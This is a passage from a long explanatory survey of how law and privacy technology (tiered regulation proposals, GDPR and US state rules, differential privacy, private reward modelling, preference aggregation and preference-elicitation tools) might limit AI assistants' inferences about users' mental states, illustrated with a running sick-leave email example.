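Horiuchi's proposal, from August 2026, would apply earlier and cover more. It would apply when technology produces or shapes a representation, such as a score, label or alert; somebody presents or treats it as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, remembers, intends or is disposed; and it can be linked to an identifiable person. The rules would apply even if the representation were false or renamed "engagement" or "risk". They would cover a heart-rate reading only once somebody treated it as a sign of anxiety. They would not cover a spelling checker, a human's own guess or recommendations based only on what people chose.

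Duties would then accumulate over three stages, which Horiuchi calls regulatory objects. At the first, the designer of a questionnaire or conversation has to limit the data it collects and may not secretly draw out revealing answers. At the second, whoever holds the resulting label has to control who sees it and give the person a way to dispute it. At the third, whoever acts on the label has to justify that use. Complying at a later stage does not repair an earlier fault. If an employer obtained an applicant's score secretly, her agreement to its use does not excuse how the employer got it. The label would also come with a record of how the software produced it, because a measure calibrated in a clinic may not work in a job interview.

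How strict the duties are would depend on the circumstances:

| Level | What leads to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | None of the conditions below | Explain the inference and its limits, allow deletion, let people stop it without losing an unrelated service |
| Tier 2 | Invasive or continuous monitoring, a vulnerable person, or outsiders learning something sensitive | Get explicit, renewable permission and test accuracy for different groups |
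| Tier 3 | A major decision, a heavy cost for refusing, or a serious error that is hard to reverse | Validate the system for its actual use, with independent review and a way to challenge the result |
| Presumptively prohibited | Certain secret, coercive or non-consensual uses | Stop, unless a narrow legal exception applies |

Both applicants' cases would be in Tier 3 because the employer uses the score to decide whether to hire them. Using brain signals would not by itself change the tier, though an implanted sensor would add duties about bodily safety. If the employer scored the applicants secretly, both cases would probably move to the prohibited level. That level covers hidden or coercive inference about core matters such as mental health, religion or a vulnerable personality, when someone uses the inference for a major decision or to manipulate the person.

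The most serious objection, according to Horiuchi, is that legislators could ban harmful acts such as manipulation and unfair hiring without creating a legal category for mental-state inference. Naming the category might also make weak science look respectable. The reply is that a label can be shared many times before anyone acts on it, so rules that apply only to harmful acts come too late to control its spread. This is a good reason to regulate stored and shared labels, but a weaker reason to regulate a conclusion that is not kept after the conversation ends. Horiuchi describes the thresholds between tiers as provisional, and nobody has yet tested whether they would reduce harm.

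### Kindness and the law

The assistant that infers the woman's anxiety to phrase its answers kindly uses no sensor, so the neural-data laws don't apply to it. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply either, because the assistant makes no hiring decision and gentler wording has no legal or similarly significant effect.

The rest of the GDPR does apply. If the assistant notes that she has an anxiety disorder, that note is health data, and the company would probably need her explicit consent to use it. A note that she seemed nervous on Tuesday is probably ordinary personal data, but the company still needs a lawful reason to use it. If the assistant forms an impression without storing it, she will have little to inspect or correct.

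Regulations under Colorado's privacy act, in force since 2023, fit this situation better than the state's neural-data law because they cover inferences that indicate a mental health condition, whatever the source. A company generally needs consent to use these inferences. For people over 13, it can use them without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, it deletes the inferences and the underlying data within 24 hours, and it neither shares them nor uses them for anything else. A company might meet those conditions if its assistant inferred her anxiety, adjusted the email and then deleted the whole conversation, but it would not if the assistant saved the chat.

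In California, if an AI assistant keeps a lasting note about a woman's anxiety after she asks for help with an email, the note could be part of a profile that she has a right to see. The company's purposes for collecting or using personal information must also match what its customers reasonably expect. The regulations give the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location. The woman expects the assistant to consider her wording, but perhaps not her state of mind. The company could change that expectation by telling users clearly what the assistant infers.

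Suppose an employer provides a voice assistant that detects anxiety in a worker's speech and softens its tone. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would probably apply even if the purpose is kind, because the exceptions cover only medical and safety purposes. Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban would not apply if she typed the same words. At home, the assistant could analyse her voice, but its operator would have to tell her that it recognises emotions.

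UNESCO's Recommendation would support treating her messages as sensitive if the assistant used them to infer her mental state, but it gives her no remedy. The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose might apply because the inference is intimate. The company could then argue that her own messages are a fair basis for choosing a tone, but it would still have to show that the assistant recognises anxiety reliably.

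Horiuchi's rules would cover even a passing inference if it guided the assistant's reply. An assistant that only made small changes to its wording would normally stay in Tier 1, where the company would have to explain the inference and let her turn it off without losing help with the email. Continuously monitoring her mood would move the assistant to Tier 2. Secretly using a record of her anxiety to pressure her into keeping a subscription would be presumptively prohibited.

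Horiuchi excludes a system that is merely technically able to infer anxiety, so a regulator would need evidence that this one did. CalPrivacy's *Emerging Technology, Inference, and Identifiability* (2026), a request for advice from California's privacy agency that makes no new rules, asks how auditors could find such evidence. It notes that a model may learn to infer psychological states without anyone designing it to, and that the inference may exist only in the model's internal representations. It mentions counterfactual testing as one method. An auditor could send the assistant two versions of the sick-leave request, identical except that the writer of one sounds frightened, and compare the drafts. If only the frightened writer's draft left out the offer to work, the auditor would know that signs of fear had changed the advice, but not whether the model had represented her as afraid or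 had only learned which emails usually follow such wording.

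## Can a system learn only about groups?

An auditor may never establish whether a model has represented one woman as afraid of her manager. A company could avoid the question by building systems that don't need such representations. In aggregate-only modelling, a system learns what a group of people want without building or keeping a model of any member. For example, a company might learn from a survey that most people who offer to work while ill later wish they hadn't. Its assistant could then show everyone who asks for a sick-leave email a version without the offer. This relies on a claim about people in general, as the study of Danish car buyers did, and doesn't require inferring anything about the woman herself.

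How well this protects her depends on what a statistic about a group reveals about its members and about people who gave no data.

### A count that gives someone away

Suppose an employer surveys a team of 20 and announces that 7 of them are afraid of their manager. It also announces that 6 of the 19 who have been there longer than a year are afraid. Anyone who knows that the woman with the fever is the only newcomer can subtract 6 from 7 and learn that she is afraid. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) calls this a differencing attack. It also describes linkage attacks, which match nameless records to named ones, and membership inference attacks, which reveal whether someone's data are in a dataset.

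Differential privacy guards against all three by adding random noise to whatever leaves the database. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the standard definition. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in one record. A computation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

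δ is a tiny allowance for rare failures and is zero in the examples below. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the output. If ε is 0, the output cannot depend on anybody's record. If ε is 0.5, changing the woman's answer can make any output at most about 1.65 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is about 148 times.

For a count, the employer can meet this standard by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. At ε = 0.5, the noise shifts the count up or down by 2 on average, so the employer might announce 8.9 and 4.6, and subtracting them reveals little. Even a colleague who knew how the other 19 had answered, and thought the newcomer equally likely to be afraid or not, could be at most 62% sure of the newcomer's answer.

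An average error of 2 is a nuisance in a team of 20 but would go unnoticed among a million users. Privacy losses also add up. If the employer repeated the survey every week for a year at ε = 0.5, the total for each person would reach 26, which gives no meaningful protection. Analysts therefore treat ε as a budget. Further calculation on a published figure uses none of that budget, because weakening the guarantee would require going back to the original data.

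### Two coins

The employer still holds everyone's honest answers, since it adds noise only to what it announces. With randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, people add the noise before they give their answers. Each team member tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails.

She gives her true answer with probability 3/4, because half the time she is honest and a quarter of the time the second coin happens to match the truth. A frightened person is therefore three times as likely to say yes as an unfrightened one, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If p is the true share of frightened people, the expected share of yes answers is

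0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

If 60% of the answers are yes, the estimate of p is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.5, or 70%. The employer learns this without knowing whose answers were honest.

The conclusion an observer can draw about a person from one answer depends on what the observer already believed. A yes triples the observer's odds that the person is afraid, and a no divides those odds by three.

| Observer's belief that she is afraid | After a yes | After a no |
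| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 88% | 44% |

A woman who said yes can plausibly say that the coins determined her answer. But the method also records a quarter of the people who aren't frightened as frightened, which could harm them if a manager treated the answers as facts.

The estimate is also less precise. With 1,000 people, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 4.6 times as many people. With a team of 20, the margin is 43 points, too wide to be useful. Repetition weakens the protection. If a mood app asked the woman the same question on ten days, flipping new coins each time, and she said yes eight times, the odds that she was afraid would rise 729-fold. The app could make her reuse her first answer, but then it could not track changes in her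 mood.

### Private comparisons

Each comparison used to train a reward model includes the request and both replies as well as the person's choice. Some methods protect only the choice, often by randomised response. If the woman picks the apologetic draft, the software sometimes records the other one, and developers can still learn which drafts people prefer on average. But her request stays in the record, including its mention of the fever.

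Cho and Sun illustrate the problem with a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about switching drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but the details together might identify its author. Protecting only the rater's choice makes sense when paid raters judge other people's requests, but the whole record needs protection when the data are users' own chats.

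Cho and Sun's method, from March 2026, protects the whole record but adds noise only while the reward model is learning. To build the reward model, they train a small scoring layer on top of a public language model, which they leave unchanged. At each training step, the software calculates how each comparison would adjust the scores, caps that adjustment and adds noise to the result. After training, the public model drafts several replies to each new request and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Drafting and picking replies don't use the original comparisons, so they don't use up any more of the privacy budget.

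Other methods add noise while training the assistant itself. In these methods, a single comparison can require a huge adjustment if the assistant had given a reply a very low probability, so the cap on each comparison's adjustment distorts what the assistant learns. The cap is less harmful when training the small scoring layer because adjustments to that layer have a natural maximum.

Cho and Sun also derive how far the resulting assistant can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and holding fixed how far it may depart from the public model, the shortfall is at most

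d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of features the scoring layer uses. The first term is ordinary statistical error and the second is the price of privacy. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the first and quarters the second, so a company with a lot of data pays relatively little for privacy.

In their main test, they trained a reward model on 32,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using a small Google model, and held back another 8,000. The reward model scored the reply people preferred above the other one 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that add noise to the assistant's own training reached 52 to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

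These figures are hard to compare. For the rival methods, Cho and Sun measured which reply the trained assistant assigned a higher probability, and total probability tends to fall as replies get longer, whatever their quality. The comparison also includes no version without noise, so it does not show how much the privacy protection reduced performance. Quadrupling ε improved their method by less than a point, which they attribute to the unchanged language model limiting what the scoring layer could learn. In simulations, their method usually matched or beat the others, but it did worse than one of them when data were scarce and the assistant was allowed to move further from its starting point.

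The guarantee also covers a single comparison rather than everything one person contributes. If the woman contributed 20 comparisons at an ε of 0.5 each, her total ε could be 10, which would allow her data to make some outputs about 22,000 times as likely.

### Walking back from a policy

A system's actions can reveal a preference even if nobody can see its data. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested this in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a program crosses an icy grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. A reward function scores the squares, and training produces a policy, a rule for which way to move from each square. The study used 24 grids and eight training methods designed for differential privacy, with nine settings from ε = 0.1 to no noise.

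They then played an attacker who knows the grid and the policy, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards. A smaller ε made no clear difference to the reconstructions with any method, although it should have made them worse if the noise protected the rewards. The reconstructions were far from perfect, as expected when many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They showed obstacles and valuable squares in some grids, but in one grid they marked a dead end as rewarding.

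The result is weaker than it first appears. The guarantee in these experiments covered small changes to a reward function rather than one person's record among many, so it did not extend to hiding the rewards as a whole. The results may also be flat because the distance measures did not separate good reconstructions from bad ones. In two of the three families of methods, the noise had a standard deviation of 94,229 at the strictest setting and 1 at the loosest private one. A policy trained with the larger amount of noise should contain much less information about the rewards.

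Still, there is reason to expect the problem, because a policy that serves someone's wants well has to act on them, and an observer can often work out what they are from those actions. Prakash and colleagues imagine a recommender that trains a separate private policy for each user. Differential privacy hides one person's data among other people's, which isn't possible when a policy is trained on one user's data alone. If a system stocks a pantry with only small bags of crisps, visitors get a clue about the owner, however much noise the system's designers added during training.

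Policies can reveal more than rewards. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the policies of simulated robots trained without differential privacy to recover the floor plans the robots had learned to navigate, with an average recovery rate of about 96%.

### Summarising other people's chats

Companies also study conversations in bulk to find out how people use their assistants. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation and is told to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see that many people who are ill want help writing to their manager, without seeing any of their messages.

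Clio's protection depends on the models following their instructions and on the groups being large, and it offers no mathematical guarantee. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, which offers one. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and counts the keywords in each group, and a model then writes the descriptions from the keywords alone. An unusual detail from one person's chat is therefore unlikely to appear in a description. This protects that person but makes the descriptions less informative.

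In Clio, a model still has to read and summarise the sick-leave chat before the system can group it with others. The summary might mention that the user is afraid of her manager, so Clio does not help someone who objects to software making any assessment of her fears, even if the company later deletes the summary.

### The smoker who was not in the study

Suppose a company solves all these problems. It learns from differentially private data that 70% of people who apologise repeatedly for being ill would rather not offer to work. A new user then opens her first chat and apologises three times for being ill. The assistant can guess, with a 70% chance of being right, that she would rather not offer to work, even though none of the data came from her.

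More noise would not prevent this. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) shows that the ratio of two noisy counts can still be a good estimate of how likely someone is to have a sensitive trait. If 10,000 people apologise repeatedly and 7,000 of them would rather not offer to work, changing each count by 2 leaves the ratio at 70%. The paper calls a high ratio of this kind a violation of inferential privacy, which protects people against what others can conclude about them, whatever data the conclusion came from.

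The best-known defence of differential privacy on this point came out of a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau planned to add noise to its figures. Critics showed that they could predict North Carolina voters' race and ethnicity from names and addresses about as accurately with the noisy data as with the 2010 census, and concluded that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten experts replied, including Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy. Their paper, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines et al., 2021), argues that the voter predictions are science and do not compromise privacy, and compares them to a medical prediction. Research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk of cancer is higher. Scientists discovered the link before he was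 born, so the discovery cannot have violated his privacy.

They add that such a prediction may change when a voter moves across the country, even though the voter's ethnicity has not. The Census Bureau has taken a similar view. In its example, quoted in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), Alice finds that 89.4% of people in Montana reported their race as "White Alone" and guesses that Bob did too, without using any information from his form.

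*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) turns this into a causal test: an unwanted inference breaches someone's privacy only if including that person's data caused it. According to *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, a complete ban on such inferences would prevent most scientific research. European guidance on anonymisation nevertheless comes close to treating them as a failure. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) reports that the guidance defines inference as the ability to deduce one attribute from others "with significant probability". Read literally, that definition would cover a strong enough link between apologies and fear, even in perfectly noisy data.

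### Predictive privacy

In *Predictive privacy* (2023), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff starts from the same smoking example and reaches the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes between finding that smoking and cancer go together in a population and predicting that a particular smoker, Alice, will get cancer. He calls the step between them the prediction gap. On his first definition, a company violates a person's predictive privacy if it predicts personal information about them, accurately or not, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

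Mühlhoff also objects that a few people's openness affects everyone else. If a small share of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation, the company can train a model on their profiles and apply it to all the others, including those who deliberately left the question blank. Each user who agrees to share data is in effect deciding for other people. Anonymising the data doesn't help, because training the model requires only the link between behaviour and orientation. He argues that European law leaves such models largely unregulated once a company has anonymised the data.

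*How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination and social sorting* calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists". Promises of anonymity make people more willing to hand over sensitive data, and companies use the data to train models that sort everyone. The paper suggests that industry may promote differential privacy for this reason, but it offers no evidence of the motive.

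The two sides agree about what differential privacy does. Bun and colleagues are right that making a pattern easier to see did not expose any voter's census answers. Their argument should reassure a woman deciding whether to fill in a form, but it helps her much less if she wants to know whether her insurer can act on a guess about her. Refusing to fill in the form would not stop the guess, because the pattern comes from other people's answers.

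However, Mühlhoff's first definition is too broad. It covers a doctor who offers a smoker an extra scan without explaining why, because the doctor has predicted something about him without his knowledge and treated him differently, yet most patients would be grateful. Mühlhoff's second definition avoids this problem by describing predictive privacy as protection for the whole community against the predictive power of large data processors. This gives lawmakers a reason to restrict who may build and use predictive models, but unlike the first definition, it doesn't identify which predictions wrong someone. Mainz's Inference Principle would permit any of these predictions if the company had obtained the data legitimately.

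Lawmakers could also let researchers learn a pattern while limiting what others do with it. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) accepts that general inferences can cause harm, but says the system that protects individual records should not be blamed for it. An agency might still withdraw figures that foreign intelligence services were exploiting, but that would be a decision about policy rather than confidentiality.

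### A useful database can always betray someone

In 1977, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can guarantee this.

Dwork and Naor explain the idea with a parable about the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her height is a secret, and someone knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once the average height of Lithuanian women is published from a database, that person can work out her exact height. The same could happen to the woman with the fever. If her manager hears that she scored ten points above her department's average on an anxiety questionnaire, and the company publishes the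 average as 52, he knows that she scored 62. This could happen even if she skipped the company's survey and answered the questionnaire only for her doctor. Dwork and Naor note that, in a variant of their result, even people who are not in the database can lose privacy.

The general proof relies on the fact that analysts learn something new from a useful database. An opponent who could see the data could encrypt someone's secret, using that new information as the key, and give the result to an attacker. The encrypted secret looks random until the database publishes the information, which lets the attacker decrypt it. Adding noise to the published information does not prevent this if it remains accurate enough to be useful.

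Dwork and Naor admit that this attacker is "arguably contrived", since somebody has to prepare the locked secret. They do not think people should give up on protecting data. Their theorem shows that any promise about what others can learn must include assumptions about what they already know. Differential privacy avoids this by promising something narrower, that a person's own record will make little difference.

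### Twins and teams

Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, worked out what that narrower promise implies about inferences when people's data are related. They measure inferential privacy by how far an output can move an observer's odds. A computation has an inferential privacy loss of ν (nu) if, for any two values that a person's data might take,

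odds after seeing the output ≤ e^ν · odds before

If everyone's data are independent, ν equals ε. But if Athena and her identical twin always have the same data, a change in Athena's record comes with a change in her twin's, so ν doubles to 2ε. For n people whose data are always identical, ν is nε.

Most people are related more loosely. Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly everyone else's data bear on one person's. They prove that if this total is at most T for every person, and T is below 1, then ν is at most 2ε/(1 − T). The table applies their results at ε = 0.5 to an observer who starts at 50%.

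| How her data relate to other people's | Largest possible ν | Most the observer's belief could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.5 | 62% |
| One identical twin | 1 | 73% |
| Looser ties, with T = 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Ten identical people, including her | 5 | 99% |

These are upper bounds, and an observer will usually learn less. But the bound grows without limit as T approaches 1, and beyond 1 it guarantees nothing. Strong correlations are common when the same thing affects everyone in a group. If six people work for a bully, they may all be afraid of him, so a noisy count of frightened staff reveals more about each of them than you would expect from ε. A regulator who wanted to limit inferences by setting ε would therefore have to know how closely people's data are related, which differs between a random sample of the country and six people in one office.

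The same mathematics helps explain the guess about the new user. An observer who doesn't know how common a preference is learns something about everybody from each person's answer, so to him the answers are correlated. When he learns that 70% of people share the preference, his odds that a stranger has it rise from even to 7 to 3, a factor of about 2.3. With enough respondents, a company can publish that percentage accurately at any ε above zero.

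### What gets lost in the crowd

A guess based on a group also serves some people badly. If 70% of sick people would rather not offer to work, an assistant that always leaves the offer out disappoints the other 30%. Differential privacy makes this loss unavoidable for anyone with a unique preference, because it requires that changing one record hardly affect the result.

Uncommon preferences fare only a little better. Noise that is negligible in a count of a million can obscure a count of 20, and a system like Clio drops the smallest groups. Even without noise or thresholds, pooling people's choices can override a minority, as voting theory describes precisely.

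In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. *Aggregation* links this rule to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under certain assumptions, the method makes replies with higher Borda scores more likely, because a reply's Borda score depends on how often it wins when people compare it with the alternatives, and those comparisons are the training data.

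Suppose an assistant can write sick-leave emails in a brief, warm or apologetic style, and 55% of people rank the styles in that order. The other 45% put warm first, apologetic second and brief last. If a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none, the average scores are 1.1 for brief, 1.45 for warm and 0.45 for apologetic. Most people prefer brief, but warm wins because nobody ranks it last, so pooling the rankings finds a reasonable compromise here.

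Now suppose 70% rank them brief, warm, apologetic and the other 30% rank them in reverse order, perhaps because their managers punish bluntness. Brief scores 1.4, warm 1.0 and apologetic 0.6, so brief wins and 30% of users get the style they like least. The comparisons do not show that there are two groups, because brief would also beat apologetic 70% of the time if every person preferred brief on seven days out of ten.

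The link to the Borda count holds only if developers sample the comparisons from the assistant's own replies and the standard choice formula is correct. *Aggregation* notes that in practice developers may sample too many long or controversial replies, or recruit raters with unusual tastes. Either can change which reply wins, even though no one chose a different voting rule.

Developers could train a separate reward model for each group, which Cho and Sun suggest as future work. By their formula, dividing the comparisons equally among ten groups would make the ordinary error in each group ten times as large and the error added by privacy protection a hundred times as large. The smallest groups, which lose most from pooling, would have the least accurate models. To choose the right model, the assistant would also have to know or guess which group the woman belonged to, and it could not put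 her in a group such as "people who are afraid of their managers" without inferring something about her mind.

Community Notes, which lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to posts, takes a different approach. *Aggregation* describes how it scores a note:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's slant) + noise

The software estimates every term from past ratings and accepts a note only if its quality is high enough after the fourth term accounts for ideological agreement. A note that pleases only the largest camp therefore fails, however large that camp is. But to keep a majority from outvoting everyone else, the software has to estimate each rater's ideological position, which many raters never stated.

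## Can a system serve one person while inferring less about them?

An assistant that knows only what most people want can write a good email for the woman with the fever if she wants the same things. Otherwise, it has to learn something about her in particular, and designers have proposed several ways to limit how much it learns.

The proposals apply at different stages. Some limit which inferences the assistant forms, and others limit whether it stores them, uses them to change a reply, or reveals them to someone else. A limit at one stage can leave the others unrestricted.

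### What an auction needs to know

A system can limit what it collects to what a decision requires. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, define this idea precisely for auctions and other procedures that turn private information into a decision. Suppose four people value a painting at 2, 6, 4 and 1. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the second person gets the painting for 4. If everyone submits a sealed bid, the seller learns all four values, even though the result would have been the same if the winner had valued the painting at 60 and the lowest bidder at 3.

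Haupt and Hitzig call this excess a contextual privacy violation. A violation occurs when the seller can tell apart two values a bidder might have held, even though both lead to the same outcome given everyone else's values. To show how the excess can matter later, they cite a 2022 lawsuit alleging that Google kept advertisers' past bids and used them to set higher minimum prices for the same advertisers.

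A rising price reveals less. The seller calls out 1, 2, 3 and so on, and people drop out when the price passes what they would pay. When the third person drops out at 4, the sale ends, and the seller never learns how much more the winner would have paid. But the seller does learn that the first two to drop out valued the painting at 1 and 2.

Haupt and Hitzig improve on this by starting with two bidders and adding another each time one drops out. Suppose the first two people start. The first drops out at 2, and the third joins and drops out at 4. The fourth then only has to say that he would not go above 4, so his value of 1 stays private. The method delays questions to the people it protects because other people's answers may make those questions unnecessary.

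Some excess information is unavoidable. Suppose two people tie at 4 behind the winner. If only one of them had valued the painting at 2, the price would still be 4, but if both had, it would be 2. The seller therefore has to learn something about at least one of them that does not affect the result. Haupt and Hitzig prove that no way of questioning people one at a time avoids this.

The same test applies to the sick-leave email. Suppose the assistant would leave out the offer to work whenever the woman's worry about her manager was above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Asking for the number would reveal whether her worry was a 7 or a 10, even though the email would be the same either way. The assistant could instead ask only whether it was above 6, or ask "Do you want to offer to work tonight?", which doesn't mention worry at all. But she might say yes to the last question because she is frightened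 and regret it the next day, in which case her choice would not reflect her preference.

Hiding information from a seller can also make it easier for her to cheat. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) gives an example in which three bidders value an object at 100, 10 and 1. To avoid learning how low the losing values are, the seller starts at 100 and works down, so she finds the winner before she knows that the price should be 10, the second-highest value. She can then charge him 100 and claim that a rival also valued the object at 100. He can't detect the lie because he sees only his own messages. A rising price can remove the incentive to cheat if the seller has to sell, but it reveals the low values.

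*Private From Whom?* (2025) describes a related tradeoff. When an auctioneer communicates with each bidder separately, bidders can learn less about one another only if the auctioneer learns more. Anyone who promises privacy therefore has to specify whom the information is kept from.

### Fewer questions, more guesses

If a seller questions people one at a time, each person can remember her own answers and tell from them what the seller has learned. Haupt and Hitzig consider this convenient, but it covers only what her answers prove. A system with data about other people can also infer what her answers make likely.

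Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, built such a system, called Pep, for users about whom an assistant knows nothing. Each request in their tests involved 20 to 30 possible preferences, such as how much detail or reassurance to include, and a typical user cared about two to four of them. Pep asks five questions and predicts the rest. It first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then represents a new user by a hidden variable, z, which might be one of several types of user, and updates its beliefs after each answer:

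P(z | all answers) ∝ P(new answer | z) · P(z | earlier answers)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of users are type 1 and 60% are type 2, and that 90% of type 1 and 20% of type 2 say yes when asked whether they want a reassuring tone. If the woman says yes, the chance that she is type 1 rises from 40% to 75%. Suppose also that 80% of type 1 and 30% of type 2 would rather not offer to work while ill. Her answer about tone then raises the chance that she feels this way from 50% to 67.5%, though nobody asked her about it. Pep can work without a name for type 1, but someone reading its statistics might call these users anxious.

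Replies that used Pep's predictions scored 80.8% for matching users' preferences on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions. A system trained by reinforcement learning scored 68.5% and needed three to five times as many interactions. On math competition problems, that system asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. Both systems served simulated users, whose preferences may follow more regular patterns than real people's.

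Pep asks few questions, but it isn't designed to infer less about the user. In one version, it picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the user's whole profile, including parts that may not affect the reply. A more private version could pick the question whose answer is most likely to change the reply, and stop asking once no answer would change it.

Even that version would sometimes have to ask about something private. In an example from Bose and colleagues, two people ask what to do about a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants ibuprofen before a race. The other is pregnant and doesn't know she should avoid ibuprofen, so she can't mention it as a concern. The assistant has to ask about pregnancy, or give advice that is safe either way.

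### Asking instead

A stricter design would act only on what people say they want. Language models have not been good at finding this out. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models with simulated users who answered questions but volunteered nothing. The models could ask up to five questions but asked 1.42 on average. In 29% of cases, an attempt at a personalised reply matched the user's preferences less well than a generic reply did. Trying to personalise also reduced accuracy by 3.5% on mathematical problems, though it raised it by 3.1% on social ones.

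Newer models may ask better questions, but people would still have to answer them. Simulated users never get bored or embarrassed. If a real user makes ten requests a day and answers three questions for each, at ten seconds a question, she spends five minutes a day answering. Her answers may also stop applying when her situation changes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a woman wants technical language when she is studying for a medical exam and plain language when she is the patient. An assistant that reuses her earlier answer will choose the wrong language, but asking every time adds to the burden.

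It is also hard to know which questions are necessary. When Li and colleagues asked three people to judge which attributes of a reply mattered in 20 situations, the three agreed only moderately.

For the sick-leave email, the assistant could show two drafts, one with the offer to work and one without. The woman can choose in a few seconds, and the assistant needs to learn only which draft she picked. Similarly, Haupt and Hitzig prove that having people take turns choosing from whatever is left reveals nothing beyond what the outcome requires. But a menu has room for only a few options, and somebody has to think of including the right one.

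### Letting people see their profile

Some systems write their conclusions about a person in ordinary sentences, which she could read if shown them. General user models, for example, turn screenshots, notifications, files and other traces of activity into statements about a person, each with a level of confidence that changes as evidence arrives. AI assistants are meant to read these statements in the background. Monteiro and colleagues adapted general user models to build the Reflective Layer, the tool behind the sick-leave example, which shows the statements on the screen instead.

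It also scores how sensitive each statement might be, to decide which ones to show first. The statement that the woman may feel work pressure while sick scored 84%. The score is a model's estimate of what people would rather keep private, so it is an inference too.

If the woman deletes the statement about work pressure, the system may write it again, because her next apologetic email will supply the same evidence. To prevent this, the system has to keep an instruction such as "draw no conclusions about stress at work", and anyone who finds the instruction can guess why she gave it. A broader instruction covering all feelings would reveal less, but it would also rule out inferences she might welcome.

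The profile may also differ from what a language model infers from her messages. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues tried to show people these inferences. They trained small programs called probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's internal activity. A dashboard displayed the estimates and let users change them, which altered the model's replies. A probe for fear of one's manager would be harder to build, because researchers would need many conversations in which they already knew whether the writer was afraid.

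### Rewriting revealing requests

People can also reword their messages to reveal less to the assistant. Dash and colleagues, who audited ChatGPT's saved memories, built a tool called Attribution Shield to help users do this. It predicts what memory ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

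The test used rewrites of about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. Some rewrites came from models with extra training on examples, and others from models given a few examples with each request. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the first group and all of the second revealed less about the user than the original messages. Two of the researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87% of the first group and 91% of the second, a difference of only one or two messages.

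A rewritten prompt can still reveal a lot about the user, even if it reveals less than the original. Someone who asks for strategies for quitting cannabis might be a worried parent, but she is more likely than most people to use cannabis herself, especially if she asks again next week. The researchers also measured how closely the new answers resembled ChatGPT's original ones, which doesn't show whether either was helpful.

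Some requests lose their purpose without the details. In one example, a woman described her symptoms and a high blood-sugar reading because she was worried about diabetes. One rewrite of her request kept the symptoms, but the other asked only in general terms about a user's data and symptoms, which is too vague for a useful answer.

A rewritten sick-leave request might be "Write a short email asking a manager for a day off sick." It leaves out the fever, the apologies and the offer to work, so the resulting email probably won't include the offer. This suits the woman if she is frightened, but not if she is conscientious and wanted the client to know that the handoff was coming.

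The tool also has to make the inference it is meant to prevent. Dash and colleagues ran it on their own institute's servers, using models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. If the company behind the assistant ran it instead, the company would receive the original message.

### Keeping the profile on the phone

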